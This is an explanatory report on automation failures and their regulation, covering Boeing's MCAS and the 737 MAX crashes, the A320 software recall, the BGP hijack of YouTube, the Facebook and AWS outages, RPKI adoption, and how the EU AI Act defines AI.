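In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). BEA, whose job was not to assign blame, gave the crew's actions a much larger part in its explanation of the crash than the appeals court did.

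### What MCAS sensed and commanded

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines made the nose rise too easily, and the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

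The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could cause it to move the stabiliser repeatedly. Indonesia's investigators identified this reliance on a single sensor as part of the problem, according to the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The A330, by contrast, compared three airspeed readings before responding.

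MCAS became much more powerful during development. The first version worked only at high speed, needed a second sensor to confirm a tight manoeuvre, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly close to a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the requirement for the second sensor to confirm the manoeuvre.

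JATR traced this change through Boeing's documents. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment.

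### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot did not respond, the stabiliser would keep moving to its limit.

| Case | Movement of the stabiliser |
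|---|---|
| Most that the original version could do at once | 0.6 degrees |
| Pilot stops MCAS after 4 seconds | 1.1 degrees |
| One full activation, taking about 9 seconds | 2.5 degrees |
| Two full activations without correction | 5 degrees |

A pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS activated again. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each of them. If they undid only c degrees each time, the error after n full activations would be

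error = n × (2.5 − c)

A pilot who corrected 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time would be 5 degrees out of trim after ten activations. The assumption holds only if the pilot corrects each activation almost fully while dealing with whatever else is wrong.

Little evidence supported the four-second assumption about pilot reaction time. JATR found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, part of which dated from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and have to wait before responding, but manufacturers were using it to predict how quickly an ordinary crew would respond to an unexpected fault.

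In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew eventually switched off the electric trim and finished the flight. Their maintenance notes did not mention that they had switched off the trim, so the next crew did not know.

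The same aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully offset it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Neither pilot was in a position to understand what was happening, because Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft operating manual.

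Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reads their report as treating Boeing as the catalyst but finding that the crash would not have happened without the other factors, which included maintenance and training. A different crew had landed safely with the same fault the previous evening, which supports this view, but that crew had an extra person to look for the cause.

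The FAA responded by telling airlines that pilots should use an existing procedure, which included switching off the electric trim. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software.

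On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor failure shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Its crew knew about the Lion Air crash and switched off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn because the aircraft was flying fast and the stabiliser was far from its proper position. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. JATR members who tried Boeing's engineering simulator found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

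The 737 MAX had made roughly 650,000 flights by the time regulators grounded it that month. Two of those flights ended in fatal crashes, about eight times the worldwide rate of one per 2.5 to 3 million flights that JATR gives for the preceding years.

### How a simple function escaped full review

MCAS used a table of values and a few fixed conditions. It did what its requirements specified, so even perfect compliance with DO-178C would not have prevented the crashes. The failure was in the safety assessment and in who was allowed to see it.

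Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major in ordinary flight, on the assumption that pilots would correct it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. For less usual manoeuvres Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous, which meant it could happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. It then counted the aircraft as being in that part of its flight range only one time in a thousand, which gives

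10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The equipment itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for making a system look safer.

Boeing also missed the danger because it focused on the worst case. It analysed what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so nobody updated the analysis when MCAS was added. A single false reading was supposed to be less serious, but MCAS had made it potentially fatal by itself.

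The 737's age also mattered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts the MAX as the 12th version of a design from the 1960s. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, regulators mainly review the changed parts and whatever those parts affect. This saves a lot of work, and an old design with a long safety record has advantages. But this process left the description of MCAS scattered across revised versions of older documents. Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker already used an earlier form of it.

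The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Competition with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

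A law aimed at AI would probably not have covered MCAS. The software could move the stabiliser far enough to crash the aircraft, but it was too simple to meet most definitions of AI.

### The 2020 certification law

Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it would act only if both sensors agreed and only once for each false reading. Boeing also made sure that pilots could always overpower it with the control column (Boeing). These are fairly ordinary engineering measures that Boeing could have included from the start.

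Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that controls the aircraft or changes its path "without being commanded by the flight crew", and how that system can fail. That description covers MCAS and is very close to a legal definition of embedded automation.

The Act also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people, including pilots, will respond. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. Delegation continues, which seems unavoidable given how few engineers the FAA has. JATR had not objected to delegation in principle, provided the regulator stayed sufficiently involved.

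Some changes took years. An advisory group recommended in 2001 that the FAA update its guidance on safety assessments. JATR complained that the FAA was still using the old guidance, and the FAA adopted a new rule only in August 2024. The 2020 Act required new airliners approved after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system that helps pilots work out which warning matters most. Two further versions of the MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing added other safety features, including a better check on angle-of-attack readings. It is too early to tell how much safer the Act has made new designs, because few have gone through the whole certification process since.

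### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots. At least 15 people went to hospital after the aircraft diverted to Tampa. Investigators suspected a fault in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up and down and from side to side.

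Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depended on. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1. This is a well-known problem at high altitude, and designers normally include checks to catch it. The vulnerability was linked to a recent version of the software. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act before the next flight, and EASA issued an emergency order the same day. The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service.

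Engineers could reinstall the previous software version on most of the aircraft in a few hours, but others needed new hardware. By 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to fix.

The recall shows that even the most demanding software standard doesn't catch everything, and that one update can introduce the same flaw into thousands of aircraft. It also shows that the system can work well after approval, since Airbus and the regulators went from one incident without deaths to a worldwide correction in about a month. Their decision was easier than the one about whether to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, because a safe earlier version of the software was available and most aircraft lost only a few hours of flying. Grounding the MAX would have stopped every aircraft of that type for as long as Boeing needed to redesign MCAS.

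### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is a poor fit for neural networks because a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can trace each of those to a requirement. The program that runs the network may be only a few loops of arithmetic, which engineers can trace to requirements and test completely. But a network that recognises runways could pass every test of that code and still miss a runway covered in snow.

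In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to prepare for the EU AI Act, which leaves most aircraft safety to aviation law. Its approach adds "learning assurance" to the usual checks. The developer must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that the system performs well on data not used to train it. For the runway network, this would mean specifying the weather, lighting and types of runway, then checking the training data for gaps, such as a lack of snowy conditions.

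The first proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA's earlier guidance also excludes systems that keep learning in service, because an aircraft whose behaviour changed after approval would no longer be the one the regulator had assessed.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn. It proposes working within the existing approval system and starting with uses where failure would do little harm, to gain experience before moving on to more critical ones. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it. Engineers from industry and the regulators have been drafting a joint standard for developing machine learning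 systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

EASA and the FAA apply AI-specific scrutiny within their sector rules, adding requirements where the technique creates a new problem but keeping the hazard categories that apply to everything else on the aircraft. Those categories are the main obstacle to using neural networks for critical functions. Demonstrating a catastrophic failure rate of one per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing, which is as impossible for a neural network as for conventional software. A network's development process also provides less evidence to make up for the missing tests.

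A manufacturer can lower the category by having a pilot supervise the network, and both regulators want to begin with networks that assist pilots. The approval would then depend on how quickly a pilot notices that the network is wrong. JATR recommended that manufacturers justify such reaction times for each failure, under realistic conditions and with all the alarms that would accompany it. If the network is almost always right, manufacturers would have to test reaction times with pilots who had learned to trust it.

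## Internet routing and cloud outages

A network can announce that it is the route to YouTube without anyone's approval, whereas an airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry passengers. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom made such an announcement by accident, and routers around the world sent it traffic meant for YouTube. Longer outages at Facebook in 2021 and Amazon Web Services in 2025 began with automation inside the companies' own networks.

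### How networks announce routes

Each of the internet's networks has its own number and one or more blocks of addresses. A network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce its blocks to its neighbours. A neighbour that accepts an announcement adds its own number and passes it on, so a distant router receives a list of the networks between it and the destination. If a router has several routes to the same block, it first applies its operator's preferences, which mostly reflect who pays whom. Among routes that the operator ranks equally, the router normally takes the one with the shortest list.

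An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, has 32 bits, which people usually write as four numbers from 0 to 255. Engineers describe a block by its first address and the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. A block written /n therefore contains

2^(32 − n) addresses

so a /22 has 1,024 addresses, a /24 has 256 and a /25 has 128.

Address blocks can overlap. A router always uses the narrowest block that contains the destination address, however long the path. A company can therefore announce a large block from its head office and a small part of it from a branch abroad, and traffic for the branch will go straight there. But a false announcement of a narrower block also overrides the true one at every router it reaches.

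A BGP announcement contains no proof that it is true. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) points out that BGP's decades-old design has no built-in security features to verify announcements. An internet provider is supposed to know which address blocks its customers hold and to reject anything else they announce. Networks further away usually rely on that first check, an arrangement that CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls "transitive trust". Vint Cerf, who helped develop the internet's basic protocols, told the commission's chairwoman that he wished he had known at the start how much security the internet would need.

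### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) that the obvious method is a list of forbidden addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead created its own route to the block of addresses that contained YouTube's website. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski think, in *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), that this route discarded the traffic. The route affected only people in Pakistan as long as it stayed inside Pakistan Telecom's network.

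At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, the route leaked to PCCW Global, one of Pakistan Telecom's providers. PCCW passed it on to the rest of the internet without checking it. The address blocks and times come from *YouTube Hijacking* by RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East.

| Block | Range | Who announced it (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255 | YouTube, throughout |
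| 208.65.153.0/24 | 208.65.153.0 to 208.65.153.255 | Pakistan Telecom from 18:47, YouTube from 20:07 |
| 208.65.153.0/25 | 208.65.153.0 to 208.65.153.127 | YouTube from 20:18 |
| 208.65.153.128/25 | 208.65.153.128 to 208.65.153.255 | YouTube from 20:18 |

YouTube's website had three addresses: 208.65.153.238, 208.65.153.251 and 208.65.153.253. Both YouTube's /22 route and the false /24 route covered all three. Routers prefer the more specific route, so every router that received both sent YouTube's traffic towards Pakistan. Within two minutes, the false route had reached its maximum spread among the networks that RIPE NCC monitors. All of YouTube's DNS servers, which translate its name into an address, were also among the 256 addresses that the false route covered.

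YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same /24. The two routes were now equally narrow, so routers could choose between them by path length. In RIPE NCC's own network, YouTube's route and the shorter of the two routes to Pakistan each listed three other networks, and RIPE NCC's network kept using the route to Pakistan. At 20:51 Pakistan Telecom's network number began to appear twice in the false route, which made it one entry longer, and a minute later RIPE NCC's network switched to YouTube's route.

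Routers everywhere would have preferred the two /25s to the false route because they were narrower, but few networks received them. Many operators ignore blocks smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. RIPE NCC later found that 105 of the networks it monitors had the /24 and only 21 had the /25 containing the website.

The diversion ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the route. No router had malfunctioned. A routine check at PCCW would have kept the mistake inside Pakistan, but YouTube could not make PCCW perform it.

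### Facebook's name servers withdraw their routes

A command run during routine maintenance, not a false route, took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Engineers ran it to measure the available capacity of the backbone, Facebook's private network between its data centres, but it disconnected the entire backbone, according to Facebook (2021). The company's program for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but the program had a bug.

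Facebook's smaller sites, which connect the backbone to the public internet, were still running. Some of their servers answer DNS queries, and other networks find these servers through BGP. If a DNS server couldn't reach the data centres, it withdrew its route, because this normally meant that something was wrong with its connection. The rule makes sense when one site is cut off, since users can get their answers from another. On 4 October the sites all lost contact with the data centres at the same time, so their DNS servers withdrew their routes and nobody could reach them, even though they still worked.

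Having many sites did not protect against this common-cause failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of ten sites loses contact with the data centres 1% of the time. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all ten are cut off at a given moment is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they share a backbone that fails for one hour in ten years, the chance is at least 10⁻⁵, however many sites there are.

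The withdrawal made Facebook impossible to find, though it didn't start the outage and the apps could hardly have worked without their data centres anyway. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools Facebook's engineers would normally have used to investigate. Their backup connection to the equipment was down too, so they had to go to the data centres in person. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. It still considers this a good tradeoff, because it needs protection against intruders every day and hopes to need such repairs very rarely.

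A more cautious rule might have let a DNS server keep its route if all the others had already withdrawn theirs. This would not have brought the apps back, but it might have kept some internal tools working. It would also have spared other networks some trouble. Phones and computers kept looking up Facebook's address, and stray DNS traffic rose by 40% worldwide, according to a network researcher quoted in Krebs on Security (2021). Many organisations noticed their own networks slow down.

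Facebook handled the restart much better. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all the traffic at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. The company had regularly practised for this by deliberately shutting down a service, a data centre or a whole region. It had never rehearsed losing the backbone, but the engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually, and there were no further system-wide failures. The drills were consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since they gave people practice at a task they rarely perform when automation is working.

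### The race inside Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, including many that run websites, banks and call centres. AWS also uses one of its products, a database called DynamoDB, to run many of its other services. The database's DNS record lists the addresses of its load balancers, the machines that share incoming traffic among servers. The list changes constantly, so AWS automated the updates.

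Two kinds of program manage DynamoDB's DNS records, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A Planner regularly produces a new plan specifying which load balancers to use. Three identical programs called Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, pick up the latest plan and copy it into the DNS records. Before starting, an Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It does not check again, because copying a plan normally takes very little time.

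Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one Enactor in northern Virginia was unusually slow.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Database's DNS record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer, then gets delayed | Not yet involved | Correct |
| 2 | Still working through other records | Applies a much newer plan everywhere | Correct |
| 3 | Overwrites the record with its old plan | Begins to clear out old plans | Out of date |
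| 4 | Finished with this record | Deletes the old plan, which is now in use | Empty |

This is a race condition, the same type of error that disabled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Because the active plan was gone, no Enactor could apply a new one, and people had to repair the record by hand.

AWS ran three Enactors so that it could lose one without harm, but the fault could occur only with two of them running, which supports Perrow's warning about backups. It also supports his critics, because repeating the check at the moment of writing would probably have prevented the error without removing the backups. Both kinds of program were conventional automation, unlike the AI coding agents involved in some later outages.

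### How the failure spread

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began. The outage continued for almost twelve more hours because other services had been disrupted in the meantime.

The first of these was EC2, which rents out virtual computers. A manager program keeps a lease on each physical server and has to use the database to renew it every few minutes. Without the database, the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the manager had so many leases to set up that they expired before it could finish.

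An overloaded program can work at full speed without finishing any request before it expires. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. If 3,000 servers each send a request at once, it finishes in three minutes. If 12,000 do, it handles 5,000 in time and the other 7,000 expire. Those 7,000 servers send new requests, but these wait behind the expired ones, which take seven minutes to clear. By then the new requests have expired too, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Emptying the queue and slowing down new requests breaks the cycle.

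AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other things before doing roughly that at 4:14 a.m. All servers had leases again by 5:28.

EC2 then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new machines started without a working connection. The programs that check the health of AWS's load balancers brought these machines into service too early and, when the machines could not communicate, marked working load balancers as faulty. The next check often passed, so equipment went in and out of service repeatedly. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which then began to move traffic away from whole groups of data centres, taking working equipment out of use. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off this automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

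As at Facebook, a health check treated a widespread problem as a local one and removed working equipment from service. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove this way.

AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a program there returned invalid account data, which prevented customers from reporting problems. Callers to companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because the service looked up its users in Virginia. AWS fixed the last of the affected Redshift systems at 4:05 the following morning. It also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

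### Route signing

No public authority is in charge of BGP. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, publishes the protocol, and five regional registries, including RIPE NCC, hand out addresses. None can force a network to check its customers' announcements. MANRS, a set of norms that network operators launched in 2014, includes this check, but joining is voluntary.

When YouTube lost its traffic in 2008, RIPE NCC's members were discussing digital certificates for address blocks. Those discussions eventually led to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. According to Kentik, a network monitoring company, RPKI requires two steps: the holder of a block signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. The record can also set the smallest part of the block that may be announced.

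If YouTube had signed an authorization for its /22 and PCCW had checked routes against it, PCCW's routers would have rejected the false /24 because it came from the wrong network. But if the authorization had allowed nothing narrower than the /22, YouTube's own emergency /24 and /25s would have been invalid too.

Routers normally accept a route that has no record. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains that an expired record therefore usually does little harm, because the route only becomes unknown and traffic keeps flowing. The exception is an address block with two records for different networks, where the expiry of one can make a legitimate route invalid. Accepting routes without records is the opposite of Facebook's rule, under which a server that had lost contact removed itself. It makes RPKI weaker as a security measure but much less likely to cause an outage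 itself.

RPKI records covered most IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024 (Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024)). By February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid (APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026)). A different count, by the network company Hurricane Electric, put coverage at 67.4% in late June (Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026)). Some places moved very fast once they started. Indonesia went from 66% to 90% (APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025)), and China signed most of its routes within weeks.

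Measuring how many networks reject invalid routes is harder, because a network that never checks is still partly safe if its provider does. Chung (2026) reports that the number of invalid blocks visible to *RoVista*, a project that tests for this, has fallen from 40–50 to around five. The drop makes further measurement difficult, but it is good evidence that checking works.

RPKI checks only the network at the end of a route. Pakistan Telecom could have passed the check by announcing a path that falsely ended with YouTube's network number. The forged route would have been one step longer than a real one from the same place. If YouTube's record had also forbidden narrower blocks, the forged route would have had to compete with the real one for the same block of addresses, which would have limited the damage to networks nearer Pakistan Telecom. A newer kind of record lists each network's providers,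 so that other networks can recognise an impossible path. Only 556 networks had published one by the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier (APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026)). That is less than 1% of all networks.

### The stalled American proposal

In June 2024 the FCC proposed requiring American broadband providers to write plans for securing their routes with RPKI. The nine largest would also have to report data every quarter (FCC, 2024). Smaller ones would only have to show their plans on request. All five commissioners approved the proposal, including Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025.

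The FCC's proposal was mild and mostly required reporting, but the industry disliked it. Communications Daily's *ISPs* (2024) reports that USTelecom, a trade association, told the FCC the proposal would put attorneys instead of engineers in charge of security priorities. The Biden administration supported narrow reporting requirements and urged the FCC to preserve the "highly successful multistakeholder model" of internet governance. The Internet Society and the Global Cyber Alliance, two non-profits that have run MANRS, had already objected that spring to the FCC setting security rules for BGP (Security Boulevard's *FCC Pushes Ahead with Internet Routing Security Requirements* (2024)).

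The legal basis was also weak. The FCC relied mainly on its recent decision to treat broadband as a telecommunications service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024). A federal appeals court rejected that classification in January 2025.

The FCC has not formally withdrawn the proposal. Its August 2026 agenda still lists the proposal among long-term actions, with the next step "undetermined" and no entry since September 2024. But the commission's general attitude has changed. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) cancelled a separate network security ruling that the FCC had issued after Chinese hackers broke into at least eight American communications companies. The commission called that ruling unlawful and ineffective, and preferred the improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily.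 One of the three commissioners dissented.

### Financial regulators and their banks' suppliers

Financial regulators took an interest in cloud computing because the banks they supervised had begun to depend on a few technology companies that nobody supervised as suppliers to banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and a similar British regime let regulators oversee those companies directly.

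Under DORA, financial firms must register their technology contracts. Regulators used these registers to work out how much the financial system depends on each supplier, whether the supplier supports critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). On 18 November 2025, four weeks after the AWS outage, the regulators published a list of 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. The regulators can now examine whether these companies manage their risks properly.

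Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not yet designated any companies under them when AWS failed in October. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage that month, presumably this one, as a sign of how much British finance relied on a few suppliers. The Treasury later designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July 2026 (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). The four must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. A parliamentary committee welcomed the list but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026)).

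Both regimes apply to a supplier because of who depends on it, regardless of the technique its software uses. They are still sector rules, but they reach companies outside the sector. The British one covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, so a hospital that rents the same servers benefits only indirectly. In the EU, a broader cybersecurity law, NIS2, also applies to cloud companies.

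A regulator probably would not have found the race condition between the Enactors, which AWS's own engineers had missed. More realistically, it could have asked whether AWS had a procedure for restarting EC2 after losing the database, which AWS did not have. Asking this would not have required access to the code. The question still might not have revealed the gap, because Knight Capital's reviewers also had a duty to look for weaknesses and mostly listed the controls the firm already had.

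### How well voluntary governance has worked

The argument for leaving routing to engineers is stronger than three outages may suggest. The number of networks using BGP-4 has grown about seventyfold since 1994, and none had to wait for a regulator. The 2008 diversion began with a government order, and network operators ended it themselves after two and a quarter hours. RPKI, which Kentik credits with helping to reduce major disruptions from routing mistakes, spread largely without legal compulsion.

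National law would also have had trouble reaching the companies responsible in 2008. The FCC's proposal would have covered neither Pakistan Telecom nor Hong Kong-based PCCW.

The record on route security is much weaker. Certificates were under discussion in 2008, but records didn't cover most IPv4 routes until 2024. The delay wasn't mainly technical. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that holders could secure nearly half of the remaining unsigned IPv4 blocks, and over 70% of the IPv6 ones, with minimal effort.

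Incentives explain much of this. PCCW would have paid for a check that protected YouTube, and YouTube would have gained little by signing its address block while hardly anyone checked. If 20% of address holders sign and 20% of networks check, both spread at random, a network rejects a false route to a block only 4% of the time. At 60% each, it does so 36% of the time. Early adopters therefore benefit least. Real networks do somewhat better, because a large provider that checks also protects many of its customers.

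Mandatory rules don't necessarily arrive sooner than voluntary ones. The North American grid waited 15 years for a rule on failed alarms, but the law did set a minimum that even the least careful company had to meet. RPKI still has no such minimum, and a careless provider can harm networks that have done everything right.

None of this would have helped Facebook or AWS. Facebook withdrew its own routes, and RPKI doesn't prevent a network from doing that. Neighbouring networks could see the results, but not the audit program's bug or the rule in the DNS servers. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that, from outside, it looked as though someone had pulled out the cables. Almost everything the public knows about the causes of the two outages comes from the companies' own accounts. Both accounts are detailed and fairly frank, but each company chose what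 to include, and no independent investigator like the one that examined Air France 447 published a separate account.

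## How the EU AI Act and other AI rules classify these systems

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on a class of "high-risk" systems and leaves most other AI alone. Critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But few if any of the programs behind the earlier failures would count as AI if companies introduced them in Europe today. Most would stay outside the high-risk class even if engineers rebuilt them with machine learning.

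A high-risk system needs risk management, data controls, human oversight and registration, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act places few or no requirements on AI systems outside the high-risk class.

### What counts as AI

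Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can affect the physical or virtual world. The system may keep learning after release but does not have to.

The crucial word is "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that machine learning counts, and so do older programs that reason from knowledge supplied by experts, such as early systems for medical diagnosis. The guidelines exclude four other kinds of program:

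| Excluded | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing by fixed, human-written rules | A database search for last month's customers |
| Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb | A chess program that scores positions without learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's |
| Some tools for mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up an established method |

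Most of the earlier systems fall under the first exclusion. Waddell & Reed's 9% program, automatic generation control, protective relays, MCAS and internet routers follow only rules that people wrote in advance.

The state estimator, which estimates the condition of a power grid from imperfect meter readings, is harder to classify because it searches for the best fit. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but it excludes systems that accelerate or approximate established methods such as linear regression. A state estimator works much like a regression, so it probably falls outside the definition of AI. A version that used machine learning might also fall outside, because the Commission excludes physics-based systems in which machine learning estimates some quantities and passes them to an established physical model.

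Under paragraph 42 of the guidelines, one indication that a system does only basic data processing, and so isn't AI, is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". The long history of embedded automation therefore becomes a reason to keep it outside AI law.

Paragraph 44 goes further and excludes a system that uses machine learning to predict traffic on a satellite network, then allocates power and bandwidth based on the prediction. The Commission reasons that the system performs about as well as established methods, and that its adjustments improve computational performance rather than change how it makes decisions. It is hard to see how the second reason applies, since dividing bandwidth between regions is a decision that users would notice. A company could use the same reasoning to argue that a learned program for directing internet traffic isn't AI.

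The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the Commission's guidelines when they were first published in February 2025. Recital 12 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes inference as going beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), ICCL takes this to mean that any one of the three is enough. But the Commission says that some optimisation systems can infer and still do only basic data processing. ICCL calls this a contradiction and argues that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant.

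ICCL has the better reading of the text. A program's age doesn't show how it works, and a neural network installed today will eventually be old. But the disputed sentences are still in the version of the guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

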